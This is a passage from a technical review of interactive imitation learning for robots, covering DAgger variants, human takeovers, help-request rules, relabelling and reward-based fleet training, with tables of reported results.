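Weihs and colleagues built several small tasks to measure the effect of a teacher seeing more than the learner. In one, three doors open freely, and one gives a reward of 2 while the other two give −2. A fourth door always gives 1 but needs a ten-digit code, which stays the same between rounds. The teacher can see which door gives 2 and opens it. An imitator can't see this, so it picks among the three free doors at random and should average −0.67.

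In other tasks, the learner has to cross a grid with walls or rivers of lava. The harder versions are dark until the learner uses a switch, but the teacher knows the map and never uses the switch. The table shows average rewards, which can be at most 1 in the grid tasks.

| Task | Cloning | DAgger | Reward only | ADVISOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four doors | −0.62 | −0.59 | 0 | 1 |
| Lava, dark | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
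| Walls, dark | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Lava, lit | 0.88 | 0.14 | 0 | 0.18 |

DAgger did not solve the problem of a teacher that never turns on the light. It also did far worse than cloning on the lit lava grid. One possible reason is that an untrained learner soon steps into lava, which ends the rollout before DAgger can collect labels from further along. This can't be the whole explanation, because on a lit grid with harmless walls, DAgger still scored only 0.31, compared with 0.96 for cloning.

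### Using reward, or a less informed teacher

ADVISOR, the method that Weihs and colleagues propose, imitates where imitation is possible and learns from reward elsewhere. It trains an extra policy purely by imitation and measures the distance d between that policy's action probabilities and the teacher's. The main policy's loss in each state is

w × (imitation loss) + (1 − w) × (reward-based loss), with w = e^(−αd)

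At the start of the listening example, the imitator gives the teacher's door a probability of one half, so d is ln 2. With α = 4, w is 1/16, so the learner trains mostly on reward and can discover that listening leads to more of it. After listening, the imitator can match the teacher exactly, so d falls to 0 and the learner trains on the teacher's labels instead.

Neither kind of training alone was enough for the four doors. The locked door has 59,049 possible codes, and the learner trained only on reward never opened it. ADVISOR presumably succeeded because reward taught the learner to avoid the risky doors, and the teacher's labels then supplied the code.

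ADVISOR requires a reward signal and enough exploration to find the useful action, and it isn't always the best choice. In a realistic indoor simulator, it reached a given location in 88% of trials, compared with 77% for imitation on the learner's rollouts and 79% for reward alone. But when the task was to find a type of object, it succeeded in 30%, compared with 14% for DAgger and 32% for reward alone. On the lit lava grid, a variant that also used demonstrations scored 0.96.

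Another remedy is to change the teacher. A teacher that doesn't know which door leads to the reward has to listen too, so its demonstrations would include listening. Weihs and colleagues tested a related idea by limiting how far the teacher could see in a two-dimensional version of the corridor. Learners trained by behavioral cloning did nearly as well as possible when the teacher saw only as far as they did, and much worse when it saw even slightly further. In concurrent work, Warrington and colleagues train the teacher together with the learner so that the teacher adapts to what the learner can see.

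That isn't possible with a fixed planning program. It also gives up some of the recipe's original advantage, since a teacher with perfect information is much easier to train. ANYmal's learner could not even learn to balance without such a teacher. A reasonable compromise might be to remove only the information that the learner could never work out from its own history, but the designer has to know what that is. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022) gives an algorithm that determines whether imitation is possible when the teacher and learner observe different things. Someone has to supply the algorithm with a diagram of what causes what.

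### When acting like the teacher is enough

Whether relabelling can close a gap depends on what the learner would find out by trying to do what the teacher does. ANYmal discovers a step by harmlessly hitting the edge with its foot as it walks, and it learns from the teacher's labels how to use that information. But Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their robot will walk off a cliff if someone commands it to, since it feels the ground only by stepping on it. The first informative sensor reading comes too late for any label to help.

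*Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a small push that reveals how an object responds to force. Suppose a simulated teacher knows the weight of every box and always lifts with the right force. If a learner can lift too gently, feel that the box hasn't moved and try again, its rollouts contain the information it needs, and relabelling can teach it to adjust. If the first lift might break the box, the learner should push it gently first. The teacher has no reason to do that, so the learner has to learn to push from a reward or from a teacher that doesn't know the weight either.

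## Studies of human teachers and what their labels cost

Most teachers in the simulator experiments were programs. DAgger's original protocol is much harder for people, because a driver normally watches how the car responds and adjusts. Under this protocol, the person's steering has no effect when the learner drives alone, and the car follows only some of it when the two share control.

*HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) describes how shared control affects a driver. The car seems to respond late because many of the driver's commands never reach the wheels. People react by overcorrecting or changing their habits, so their labels no longer show how they would normally drive. Switching control can make a car unstable even when the person and the network could each drive it steadily alone. In the paper's DAgger experiment, the person's share of the actions started at 85% and was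 multiplied by 0.85 each round. By the fourth round it was 52%, so control changed hands at about half of all time steps.

### A drone in the forest

Ross, Melik-Barkhudarov and colleagues (2012), in *Learning Monocular Reactive UAV Control in Cluttered Natural Environments*, trained a 420-gram, four-rotor drone to avoid trees. The drone flew forward at a constant speed, and a linear controller set its sideways speed from the images of a single camera. In the first round, a pilot flew the drone. Pilots avoid trees early, so the demonstrations contained almost no hard turns close to a trunk. In the next two rounds, the drone flew itself, and the pilot provided the correct joystick commands as labels.

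The pilot tended to turn too hard because nothing showed the effect of a command. Ross and colleagues added a line to the camera image that moved with the joystick and showed roughly where the drone would go. The pilot's reactions also came late. If a person needs 0.3 seconds to react and the drone flies at 1.5 metres per second, the drone travels almost half a metre before the person responds to an image. Playing the recording at a third of normal speed reduces this distance to 15 centimetres. A poor policy could also fly the drone into a tree, so the pilot was able to take over or force a landing.

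| | Park | Dense forest |
|---|---|---|
| Trees | one per 12 × 12 m | one per 3 × 3 m |
| Speed | about 1 m/s | 1.5 m/s |
| Training flights | 1 km | 1.2 km |
| Drone's average distance per failure | 50 m | 40 m |
| The same, leaving out failures due to the narrow camera view, branches or leaves | 120 m | 120 m |
| Pilot | over 220 m without a failure | 80 m per failure |

In the park, 61% of the failures involved an obstacle outside the camera's view, or branches and leaves that were hard to see. Better labels would not have prevented most of these failures. The forest drone had a sharper camera, which may partly explain why it did nearly as well among many more trees. Its second policy was slightly worse than its first, and the third was much better, so stopping after two rounds would have made the method look ineffective.

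Labelling took little time. Flying one kilometre at 1 metre per second takes about 17 minutes. If the three rounds were equally long, labelling the last two at a third of normal speed took about 33 minutes. But the study didn't compare the policy with one trained on the same amount of extra demonstrations, so it doesn't show whether labelling was the best use of that half hour.

### Labelling compared with demonstrating

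Laskey, Chuck and colleagues (2016) tested both kinds of sampling in *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations*. Their teachers were ten students at the University of California, Berkeley, who knew robotics but not the algorithms. The students taught a robot arm to push one object clear of a cluster of four.

Each student gave 20 demonstrations with a game controller. They then gave 40 more demonstrations and labelled 40 of the robot's rollouts, in an order that varied between students. To label a rollout, they watched it at half speed and used a mouse to indicate how the arm should have moved, with a graphic on the picture showing the size of the movement. A session took about two hours.

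Policies trained on 60 demonstrations succeeded about 60% of the time, compared with about 40% for policies trained on 20 demonstrations and 40 labelled rollouts. Laskey and colleagues looked for two possible causes of the difference.

One was inconsistent labelling. They asked five of the students to demonstrate the task and then reproduce their own commands with the labelling tool. The correlation between the two sets of commands was 0.60 for rotating the arm and only 0.22 for extending it, so the labels accounted for about 36% of the variation in the students' rotations and 5% in their extensions. The tool had slow playback and a visual guide, much like the drone pilot's, but these were not enough to make the labels consistent. The pilot's task may have been easier because each label was a single sideways speed.

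The other possible cause was that the robot's early rollouts reached awkward states. A competent operator pushes forward and from side to side, but an arm that has already gone wrong may have to back out or turn sharply. Policies trained on labelled rollouts had larger errors on held-out data (for extension, 3.4 mm against 2.1 mm). Either cause could explain this, because the held-out data also contained more awkward states and less consistent labels.

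In simulations of 100 small grid worlds, Laskey and colleagues replaced the correct label with a random action 30% of the time. Both ways of collecting data then needed more rollouts but still reached the teacher's performance, at about the same rate. Random mistakes therefore average out. Late reactions and excessive turns are more harmful because they push all the labels in the same direction, so more data won't cancel them.

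In another simulation, the labels are perfect, but DAgger visits states that make them hard to learn. The robot is four times as heavy in one region as in another, so the teacher follows a different linear rule in each. A linear learner trained on demonstrations stays in the first region and matches the teacher. DAgger's early policies stray into the second region, so the learner has to fit one linear rule to labels from both, and it never converges.

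Unlucky starting demonstrations can also keep the loop stuck on a bad policy. Suppose a learner can only turn left at all three junctions of a drive or right at all three. Left is always correct on the good road, but a car that ends up on the bad road should then turn right twice. Random disturbances send a quarter of the teacher's drives onto the bad road. If the only starting demonstration is one of these, "right" is the most common label. The learner then takes the bad road every time, and each rollout adds one more "left" and two more "rights". Laskey and colleagues prove that after m starting demonstrations this risk is at least a constant times e^(−m), so it never quite disappears. Collecting more demonstrations first still reduces it. In this example, the chance that "right" is the most common starting label is 25% with one demonstration and about 1.6% with five.

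### Letting the person take over

Human-Gated DAgger (HG-DAgger) temporarily gives a human driver full control instead of sharing it step by step. The driver watches the policy, takes the wheel when the car enters a state that looks unsafe, drives back to safety, and then returns control. The system records labels only while the human is driving.

Kelly and colleagues tested HG-DAgger on a two-lane road with a parked car about every 30 metres. They trained a starting policy by behavioural cloning on 10,000 labels, then collected about 2,000 more labels in each of five rounds. In simulation, HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily than cloning or DAgger. DAgger became unstable in later rounds, and Kelly and colleagues suspect this happened because the labels got worse as the driver lost control of the car.

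The HG-DAgger researchers also tested the policies on a real car among simulated obstacles. The cloned policy had one collision and left the road six times, DAgger's policy had one collision and left the road once, and HG-DAgger's policy had no collisions and stayed on the road. The first two policies covered only about a kilometre each, so the difference between DAgger and HG-DAgger could easily be due to chance. HG-DAgger is also limited to tasks where a person can notice danger and react in time.

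Takeovers produce better labels but weaken the 2011 guarantee, which depends on the average loss over all the states the policy visits. If a car drives for 1,000 steps and the person is in control for 100 of them, the training loss measures the policy only on those 100 states. Low regret then shows only that the policies do well where the person was driving. The person could have missed or tolerated any number of errors in the other 900 states.

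The mistake that caused the takeover usually has no label either. If the car makes ten decisions a second and the driver reacts half a second after a steering mistake, the five states in between are missing from the data. The learner therefore sees how to get back from the edge of the road but not how to avoid drifting there.

The drone pilot could also take control, but until then labelled everything the drone saw. Ross and colleagues argue that the guarantee therefore still holds if some policy can stay within the region the pilot considers safe. This argument doesn't apply to HG-DAgger because that method collects no labels while the policy drives safely.

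### Learning from when people step in

The timing of a takeover is also informative. Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation*, point out that people tend to step in at bottlenecks, where the robot needs a precise sequence of actions, and to let it continue elsewhere. Their method, intervention-weighted regression, keeps the actions that the robot chose for itself and treats them as labels too:

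loss = (average error on the person's actions) + (average error on the robot's own actions)

If the person drives a tenth of the time, each of their labels counts nine times as much as one of the robot's. Training on the robot's own actions keeps the next policy close to the current one, so it still reaches the places where the person showed what to do. HG-DAgger discards these actions, so its next policy may behave differently and make new mistakes.

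Mandlekar and colleagues tested the method on a simulated arm that people controlled over the internet by moving a smartphone. One operator taught the arm to thread a rod through a ring, and three taught it to load a coffee machine. The table shows success rates in per cent.

| Data added to 30 demonstrations | Threading | Coffee machine |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.0 | 52.0 |
| Full demonstrations | 76.7 | 64.9 |
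| Takeovers, without the robot's own actions (HG-DAgger) | 75.3 | 69.6 |
| Takeovers, with intervention weighting | 87.3 | 87.5 |

The person supplied about the same number of actions in each of the last three rows. Takeovers alone did about as well as full demonstrations on threading and slightly better on the coffee machine. When Mandlekar and colleagues applied their weighting to the data from the HG-DAgger runs, success rose to 87.3% and 85.6%, so nearly all of the improvement came from the weighting rather than better corrections.

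Repeated rounds mattered less. Collecting all the takeovers in one large round made no clear difference on the threading task and lowered success by about seven points on the coffee machine task, which has more bottlenecks. The comparison also leaves out the time operators spent watching without touching the controls.

### Letting the machine ask for help

One person can't watch many robots closely, so several methods let the robot decide when to ask for help. They differ in when the person takes and returns control.

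| Method | Help starts when | Help ends when |
|---|---|---|
| SafeDAgger | a classifier predicts a large difference between the learner's action and the teacher's | the classifier predicts a small difference |
| EnsembleDAgger | the actions of several networks vary too much | they vary less than the same threshold |
| LazyDAgger | SafeDAgger's classifier predicts a large difference | the actual difference falls below a smaller threshold |
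| ThriftyDAgger | the state is novel or risky | the actual difference is small and the risk is low |

Zhang and Cho introduced SafeDAgger in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2016). In simulated driving, it needed fewer queries than DAgger and trained the policy more efficiently. Its classifier learns from states where the teacher's action is already known, so it can run without querying the teacher. EnsembleDAgger, by Menda and colleagues, trains several networks and uses their disagreement to detect unfamiliar states. Kelly and colleagues note that it had no method for choosing the disagreement threshold. HG-DAgger sets the threshold by recording the disagreement at each takeover and averaging the last quarter of these values.

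SafeDAgger can bring back the rapid switching of control that HG-DAgger was designed to avoid. If the threshold is 0.40 and the predicted differences in four successive states are 0.41, 0.38, 0.42 and 0.35, the person gets control and loses it twice. *LazyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) ends the help only when the difference falls below a second threshold, for example 0.10, so the person would keep control throughout. For this second test it uses the actual difference rather than the predicted one, because the system can calculate it while the person is driving. It also adds noise to the person's actions, as DART does, which leads to more varied states.

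They measure the person's burden as

burden = L × (number of switches) + (number of actions by the person)

where L is how long a switch takes, counted in actions. Ten takeovers of two actions each involve 20 switches, so their burden is 20L + 20. Two takeovers of ten actions each have a burden of 4L + 20. If a switch takes as long as five actions, the totals are 120 and 40, although the person gives 20 labels in both cases.

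On three simulated walking and running robots with programs as teachers, LazyDAgger reduced switches by 46% to 79% compared with SafeDAgger, but it sometimes required more actions from the teacher. On Ant, the four-legged robot, it reduced the total burden only if a switch took longer than 7.6 actions.

Hoque and colleagues then tested both rules on a real robot that had to smooth, align and fold a cloth. A person could help, but the robot received no further training. The robot succeeded in none of ten trials without help, two with SafeDAgger's rule and eight with LazyDAgger's. SafeDAgger's rule used 34 human actions and 53 switches, while LazyDAgger's used 43 actions and 21 switches. SafeDAgger often returned control before the person had finished the difficult part, and the robot then ran out of moves.

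### Novelty, risk and a help budget

A large difference between two actions isn't always dangerous. A gripper can take several paths through empty space, but a small error matters when it fits a ring over a peg. That state may also be very familiar, so disagreement between networks wouldn't reveal the danger. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, therefore combine two measurements:

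- *Novelty* is how much the actions of five networks vary, after each has trained on a different random sample of the teacher's data.
- *Risk* is 1 minus the estimated chance that the current policy will complete the task, which a separate network learns from past attempts.

The user sets a budget, the share of time steps when the robot may ask for help. With a budget of 1%, the thresholds are the levels of novelty and risk that only 1% of previously visited states exceeded. Each threshold is based on the full budget, so requests triggered by the two together can exceed it. In one experiment, the rate was 1.15% for novelty and 0.79% for risk. Help ends when the human's and robot's actions are close and the risk is below its median.

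On a simulated ring-and-peg task, policies trained with ThriftyDAgger later succeeded without help in 73 of 100 trials, compared with 57 for HG-DAgger, 48 for LazyDAgger and 24 for SafeDAgger. Hoque and colleagues conclude that the moments when ThriftyDAgger asked for help were at least as informative as those when people chose to step in. But its takeovers were longer, and after the 30 starting demonstrations, the person supplied about 4,150 actions for ThriftyDAgger and 1,700 for HG-DAgger, so some of the advantage may come from more labels. On a block-stacking task, HG-DAgger did slightly better, with 56 successes against 52, and needed fewer human actions.

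Ten people then supervised three simulated robots at once with each method. If the method let robots signal for help, they played a card-matching game until they heard a chime. With HG-DAgger, they had to watch the robots throughout. The table shows averages per person.

| Method | Takeovers | Seconds spent steering | Length of session, seconds | Tasks completed | Card pairs found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
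| HG-DAgger | 10.6 | 533 | 793 | 5.1 | – |
| SafeDAgger | 22.1 | 448 | 613 | 3.0 | 17.7 |
| LazyDAgger | 10.0 | 415 | 610 | 5.1 | 20.9 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 7.9 | 365 | 626 | 9.2 | 33.0 |

ThriftyDAgger's robots completed 80% more tasks than those of the next best method, and its users found 58% more pairs. People rated HG-DAgger and SafeDAgger as more demanding and frustrating. Three robots were hard to watch at once, and SafeDAgger's robots kept requesting help in very similar states. The study measured how well people and robots worked together during a session, but not how good the policies became from these people's corrections.

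### When a confident learner is wrong

A robot that decides when to ask for help can make a serious mistake without asking. Both of LazyDAgger's failures and three of SafeDAgger's eight failures on the cloth task happened this way. On the ring-and-peg task, LazyDAgger's trained policy failed in 9 of 20 trials even though a person was available to help. ThriftyDAgger's and HG-DAgger's policies each succeeded in all 20.

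Each warning signal can fail. Five networks that learned from similar data can all make the same mistake, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. Prakash and colleagues' city-driving network could be similarly overconfident about braking. The risk estimate is trained on past attempts, so it may miss a hazard that the robot has not met. With a fixed budget of 1%, the robot asks for help in roughly the most unusual 1% of states, even if those states are all safe or many others are dangerous.

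The signals are still useful. Kelly and colleagues started simulated drives from states above and below HG-DAgger's threshold for disagreement between its networks. The collision rate per metre was 12 times as high for drives that started above the threshold. Drives that started below it still had about one collision every 1.6 kilometres.

DAgger's teacher labels even the states where the learner is confident but wrong. If the teacher labels only the states the learner queries, those states get no labels, and the next policy can repeat the mistake. Labelling an occasional rollout, chosen at random, would be a simple way to check for such mistakes.

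A person who watches continuously prevents more failures. While collecting data for the ring-and-peg task, HG-DAgger, which relies on such a person, completed all 83 attempts. ThriftyDAgger failed in 10 of 86, SafeDAgger in 25 of 73 and LazyDAgger in 30 of 67. Such failures do no damage in a simulator but could break something on a real robot. Gao and colleagues also note that fewer interventions may reduce costs, but withholding necessary help can make a robot less safe.

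### What a label costs

Mandlekar and colleagues point out that a 30-second task with 20 decisions a second has 600 states to label. Labelling them one at a time would be very slow, but the drone pilot labelled the recording continuously with a joystick. The table gives estimates of the person's time for one such rollout. These assume that the robot needs help twice, for three seconds each time, and that a person who is called away from other work needs five seconds for each switch.

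| Method | Person's time | Labels | Seconds per label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrate the task | 30 s | 600 | 0.05 |
| Label a recording at a third of normal speed | 90 s | 600 | 0.15 |
| Watch and take over | 30 s | 120 | 0.25 |
| Answer the robot's requests | 26 s | 120 | 0.22 |

In Stagger's bound, the cost ratio C would be 3 for labelling the recording and about 4 or 5 for the two kinds of takeover. Labelling the recording seems to be the way to get corrections with the least effort, but it also gave Laskey and colleagues' students such inconsistent labels. Labels also differ in usefulness, so 120 from a bottleneck may improve the policy more than 600 from a demonstration it could already reproduce.

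The time a person spends per label changes as the policy improves. If the robot needs only one three-second takeover in ten rollouts, a person who watches all of them spends 300 seconds to produce 60 labels, or 5 seconds per label. Answering the robot's single request still takes about 0.22 seconds per label. Letting the robot request help therefore becomes more attractive once failures are rare, but that is also when a failure the robot doesn't notice is hardest to catch.

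### Relabelling old rollouts with newer policies

In all the takeover methods, the robot acts on its own for long stretches that produce no human labels. In *Old Experience, New Lessons*, Li, Della Santina and Kober (2026) label these stretches using later versions of the policy. Their method, SeRA (Set-valued Relabeling of Autonomous experience), relies on later policies to apply what they have learned from additional corrections to similar states in older recordings.

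Suppose the robot recorded a rollout in round 5 and training has reached round 20:

1. The 15 policies from rounds 6 to 20 each predict actions for the old states.
2. The latest policy's prediction becomes the label if the predictions vary little. SeRA requires at least ten later policies for this test.
3. The label becomes a range. If the robot originally steered at 0.2 and the new label is 0.6, any value from 0.2 to 1.0 counts as acceptable.
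4. Training makes actions within these ranges more likely and also uses the person's corrections.

The range matters because the policies can agree on a wrong answer. On a simulated assembly task with three parts, SeRA succeeded 98.9% of the time. The success rate fell to 36.3% when the learner had to match the new labels almost exactly, and to 9.5% without the agreement test. Using corrections alone, without relabelling, gave 93.3%, so both variants did much worse than not relabelling at all.

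The largest gain was on a task where the robot pushes a T-shaped block into place. With a program as the teacher, success rose from 57.9% to 79.8%. About 13 of these 22 points came from using corrections that covered only part of a predicted action sequence, and relabelling added the other nine. On the remaining four tasks, the policies already succeeded more than 90% of the time, and the two changes together added at most five points on each.

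Li and colleagues also found that copying the robot's own actions, as intervention-weighted regression does, lowered success on all five tasks when each method collected its own data. This conflicts with Mandlekar and colleagues' results. It may be because the simulated teacher stepped in only when the robot's action differed from its own by more than a threshold, so smaller errors stayed in the data as examples to copy. Training also ran for 250 rounds instead of three, giving those errors more chances to build up.

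A test with a real robot and a human teacher gave similar results. The robot had to pick two tomatoes from a plant and put them in a bowl. At ten samples a second, its training data amounted to about 20 minutes of demonstrations, 10 minutes of corrections and 32 minutes of the robot acting mostly alone. When trained on the demonstrations and complete corrections, the robot succeeded in 8 of 20 trials. Adding the partial corrections raised this to 12, and SeRA reached 16. The improvement from 12 to 16 is small enough to be due to chance, but it took no more of the teacher's time.

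SeRA can apply to older recordings what the person has already taught, but it can't supply a correction that nobody has given. It also discards the states where later policies disagree, although a human label might be especially useful there. Li and colleagues suggest using that disagreement to decide when to ask the person for help.

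## Corrections to robots at work

When a person supervises a working robot and takes over from it, the takeover keeps the job going and provides labels for a state where the policy was failing. Since 2022, university groups and robot companies have built training loops around such takeovers, and some of their robots have made coffee or folded laundry for hours. These tasks are longer and harder than those in most user studies, but the reports rarely isolate the effect of the corrections.

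### Weighting the data around a takeover

*Robot Learning on the Job* (Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues, 2022) describes Sirius, an early system of this kind. A policy trained on 30 to 80 demonstrations controls a robot arm, and an operator takes over when the robot seems about to fail. The next policy trains on everything recorded so far while the current one keeps controlling the arm.

Sirius gives takeovers half of the total training weight, however few there are. Demonstrations keep their natural share. The 15 robot actions before each takeover get no weight, because the operator took about two seconds to react and the robot had probably already gone wrong by then. The robot's other actions get the remaining weight. The shares in the second column of this table are invented to show the effect:

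| Kind of action | Share of the data | Share after weighting | Weight of each action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 20% | 20% | 1 |
| Takeovers | 10% | 50% | 5 |
| Robot, just before a takeover | 5% | 0% | 0 |
| Robot, at other times | 65% | 30% | 0.46 |

Mandlekar and colleagues' intervention weighting also gave takeovers half the weight, but it treated everything else as one group. After three rounds, Sirius produced better policies on two simulated tasks and on two real ones, which were inserting gears and packing coffee pods. Liu and colleagues report gains of 8% in simulation and 27% on the real arm over the best earlier methods. Performance in simulation peaked when takeovers had half the weight, which supports Mandlekar and colleagues' choice. The real-arm results come from one operator per task and one training run per method, with 32 trials each.

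Most of the data from the robot's uneventful work added little to training. In simulation, Liu and colleagues kept only the 500 rollouts with the most intervention, which on one task made up about 15% of the data. The resulting policies were at least as good as those trained on all the data, and they trained twice as fast.

They also tried reinforcement learning on the same data, with rewards for success and for the operator's actions and a penalty for the moments before a takeover. It did worse than weighted copying. One likely reason is that the operator rescued every attempt, so the data contained no failures to learn from.

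### What a correction can't teach

Corrections show a robot how to recover from errors, but they don't make it faster, because an operator has no reason to take over from a robot that is slowly succeeding. A policy trained only to copy people also has no way to learn that a different movement would work better than theirs.

*π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) gives further reasons not to rely on corrections alone. Operators disrupt the robot's work when they take over, and even experts correct it inconsistently. On one laundry task, corrections became hard to give as the robot approached the operator's speed.

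With cost labels like AggreVaTe's, a learner can outperform its teacher, but the labels are slow to collect. Several newer systems instead use recorded attempts to estimate which actions led to quick success.

### How π\*0.6 combines corrections with reward

π\*0.6 comes from the robotics company Physical Intelligence. It is a *vision-language-action model*, a large neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Its training method, RECAP, starts from a model pre-trained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations:

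1. Train the model further on demonstrations of one task.
2. Let the robot attempt the task. People mark each attempt as a success or failure, and in some attempts an operator can take over.
3. Train a second network to predict, from the camera images, how many steps remain until success. Failed attempts count as very long ones.
4. Compare predictions 50 steps apart. If the network predicts 400 remaining steps and then, 50 steps later, 330, the robot is 20 steps ahead of expectations. This difference is the *advantage* of what it did.
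5. Tag actions as "positive" if their advantage is above a threshold and "negative" otherwise. The operator's corrections always count as positive.
6. Retrain the model on all the data, with the tag as an extra input. When the robot works, the tag is always "positive".

The last step is supervised learning on pooled data, as in DAgger. The robot's poor actions stay in the data, but the model's input includes a tag marking them as poor. Li and colleagues found that simply copying the robot's own actions made policies worse, and the tags are meant to avoid this problem. The threshold also controls how much speed matters. It is usually set so that about 40% of the robot's own data counts as positive, but Amin and colleagues lowered the share to 10% for T-shirts and shorts, where the first policy was reliable but slow.

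Tagging every correction as positive assumes that operators always act well. *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026), which adapts RECAP to humanoid robots in shops, makes the same assumption. A clumsy correction therefore gets the same tag as a quick one, so the robot has to learn to work faster from the rest of the data.

The table compares the final policies with ones trained only up to step 1. Throughput is the number of successes per hour.

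| Task | Attempts without corrections | Attempts with corrections | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-shirts and shorts | 600 | 0 | throughput up 50% |
| Cardboard boxes | 1,200 | 720 | throughput doubled |
| Varied laundry | 450 | 287 | throughput more than doubled, failures about halved |
| Espresso | 414 | 429 | throughput more than doubled, failures about halved |

Most of the improvement on espresso must have come from speed. The final policy succeeded more than 90% of the time, so if its failure rate had halved, it started at roughly 80% or better. Going from 80% to 90% raises throughput by only an eighth, so doubling throughput also requires about 1.8 times as many attempts per hour.

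The only clear test of reward without corrections was folding T-shirts and shorts, which showed that reward alone can make a robot faster. Amin and colleagues did not train a policy on corrections alone for any task, or repeat the espresso and box experiments without corrections, so how much the corrections contributed is unknown. They report that in another test the robot learned to fold a shirt with its collar facing up in 97% of attempts through reinforcement learning without corrections, but their appendix lists 658 correction episodes for that test.

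How the model uses reward also matters. On the T-shirts and shorts task, two standard reinforcement learning methods trained on the same data as RECAP had much lower throughput.

Performance didn't always improve with each round. Throughput on the box task fell after the first round and doubled only after the second. The forest drone had a similar dip during training.

Physical Intelligence also had the robot make espresso for 13 hours and fold unfamiliar laundry in a new home for over two hours. The robot assembled boxes that a factory used for packaging. These runs show that the robot can work for long periods, but no other policy was tested on the same work for comparison.

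### Corrections and reward on robot fleets

*SOP* (2026), from the robot company AgiBot, reports the most direct comparison between corrections and extra demonstrations. Its robots send their recordings to a central learner and receive updated policies while they work. In one test, 80 more hours of demonstrations raised the success rate from 57.6% to 61.2%, while three hours of robot work with HG-DAgger corrections raised it from 57.1% to 80.0%. Those three hours are clock time, but AgiBot's full fleet of ten robots could have produced at most 30 robot-hours.

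This agrees with the simulated object-retrieval experiment, where labels on the learner's states helped more than a larger number of demonstration labels. However, the AgiBot comparison doesn't count the time operators spent watching.

In the main experiment, three hours with corrections brought success to 94% on restocking shelves, 96% on folding laundry and 98% on assembling boxes. RECAP did less well in the same system, especially on restocking, where the network that predicts progress has to handle many different objects. Using four robots instead of one cut the time to reach 80% success on restocking from 174 minutes to 72.

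The throughput figures leave out the time people spend resetting the scene. If an attempt takes two minutes and a reset takes one, a robot that always succeeds has a measured throughput of 30 tasks per hour but actually completes only 20.

A later AgiBot study, *Learning while Deploying* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), found that corrections alone helped much less on longer tasks. It used 16 robots to restock shelves and to do four jobs that take three to five minutes each: brewing tea, making juice, mixing cocktails and packing shoes. Its method, LWD, learns from both reward and corrections. In the table, restocking scores are success rates, and long-task scores are averages over each task's steps, with half credit for a step that needed a second try.

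| Training | Robot-hours of new work | Restocking | Long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 0 | 0.84 | 0.68 |
| Corrections (HG-DAgger) | 60 | 0.96 | 0.73 |
| Reward, no corrections (RECAP) | 120 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| LWD, before new work | 0 | 0.97 | 0.79 |
| LWD, with reward and corrections | 60 | 0.99 | 0.91 |

On the tea task, the policy trained with corrections scored 0.60, slightly below the 0.64 of the policy trained only on demonstrations. Wang and colleagues suspect that people's corrections were inconsistent. Inconsistency was also a problem when students labelled a robot's rollouts in Laskey and colleagues' study. A difference this small could also be due to chance.

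LWD's higher score may not be due to adding reward to corrections, because before its new work LWD had already trained on about 316 hours of data that HG-DAgger didn't use, including failed attempts and recordings in which people deliberately explored ways to fail. The last two rows of the table are a fairer comparison, and they show that 60 hours of work helped a great deal on long tasks. LWD also finished the long tasks about 24 seconds faster on average than the policy trained on demonstrations.

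Physical Intelligence and AgiBot each tested their own systems, and their results conflict on whether RECAP works better than corrections alone. The AgiBot studies used different tasks, and the second ran RECAP without corrections, so neither shows conclusively which works better.

Some fleets learn without corrections. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes learning across 96 robots whose operators only mark outcomes and reset the scene. This takes less skill than steering a robot, but the robots must learn to recover from mistakes on their own.

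### Takeovers as penalties

A takeover can also supply the reward. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) gives the robot's last action before a takeover a reward of −1 and every other action 0, then uses reinforcement learning to train the policy to avoid takeovers. The operator's actions are part of the data, but the policy doesn't have to copy them.

Suppose a safety driver correctly brakes hard just before a collision. A policy that copies the correction learns to brake at the last moment, while one trained to avoid takeovers learns to stay out of that situation. The takeover penalty applies only to the policy's last action before the driver steps in, which may come two seconds after the real mistake. Reinforcement learning can still discourage that mistake, because it also lowers the expected reward of earlier actions that tend to lead to a takeover.

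The method assumes that people are more likely to step in when the robot acts badly. Luo and colleagues model the chance of a takeover in state s as

β if Q(s, operator's action) > Q(s, robot's action) + δ, and 1 − β otherwise

where Q is the future reward that the operator expects from an action and δ is how large a loss the operator tolerates. With β = 0.95, the operator responds to 95% of serious mistakes and steps in needlessly 5% of the time. The operator's judgement can be better than their steering, since it is often easier to notice a mistake than to correct it well.

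They tested this with simulated operators of varying skill. The table gives scores on a scale where 100 is a very good policy.

| Task and operator's own score | Penalty, takeovers after bad actions | Penalty, random takeovers | HG-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walker, 110 | 109 | 107 | 54 |
| Two-legged walker, 20 | 103 | 19 | 12 |
| Hand turning a pen, 90 | 88 | 43 | 73 |
| Hand turning a pen, 10 | 64 | 28 | 29 |

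A policy trained with a poor operator could become far better than the operator, and it usually improved much more when the takeovers followed bad actions. Random takeovers sometimes worked too. On a one-legged hopper, an operator who scored 15 and took over at random trained a policy that scored 75, compared with 108 for well-timed takeovers. The simulated operators timed their takeovers using a separate estimate of how good each action was, and the policies got worse when Luo and colleagues made that estimate less accurate. The results therefore show what is possible when an operator controls the robot poorly but judges its actions well. With the best walker operator, a version of HG-DAgger with random takeovers scored 113, so the penalty isn't always needed when the operator is good.

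A person then supervised a real robot arm. After six rounds, or about 20 minutes, the arm succeeded every time at fitting a peg into a hole with a tolerance of 1.5 millimetres. After seven rounds, it unfolded a cloth with 95% success. This suggests that the timing of at least one person's interventions was informative enough for the robot to learn from. An operator who takes over out of impatience, or stops intervening when the robot repeats a bad habit, would teach it something other than the intended behaviour.

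### What a falling intervention rate measures

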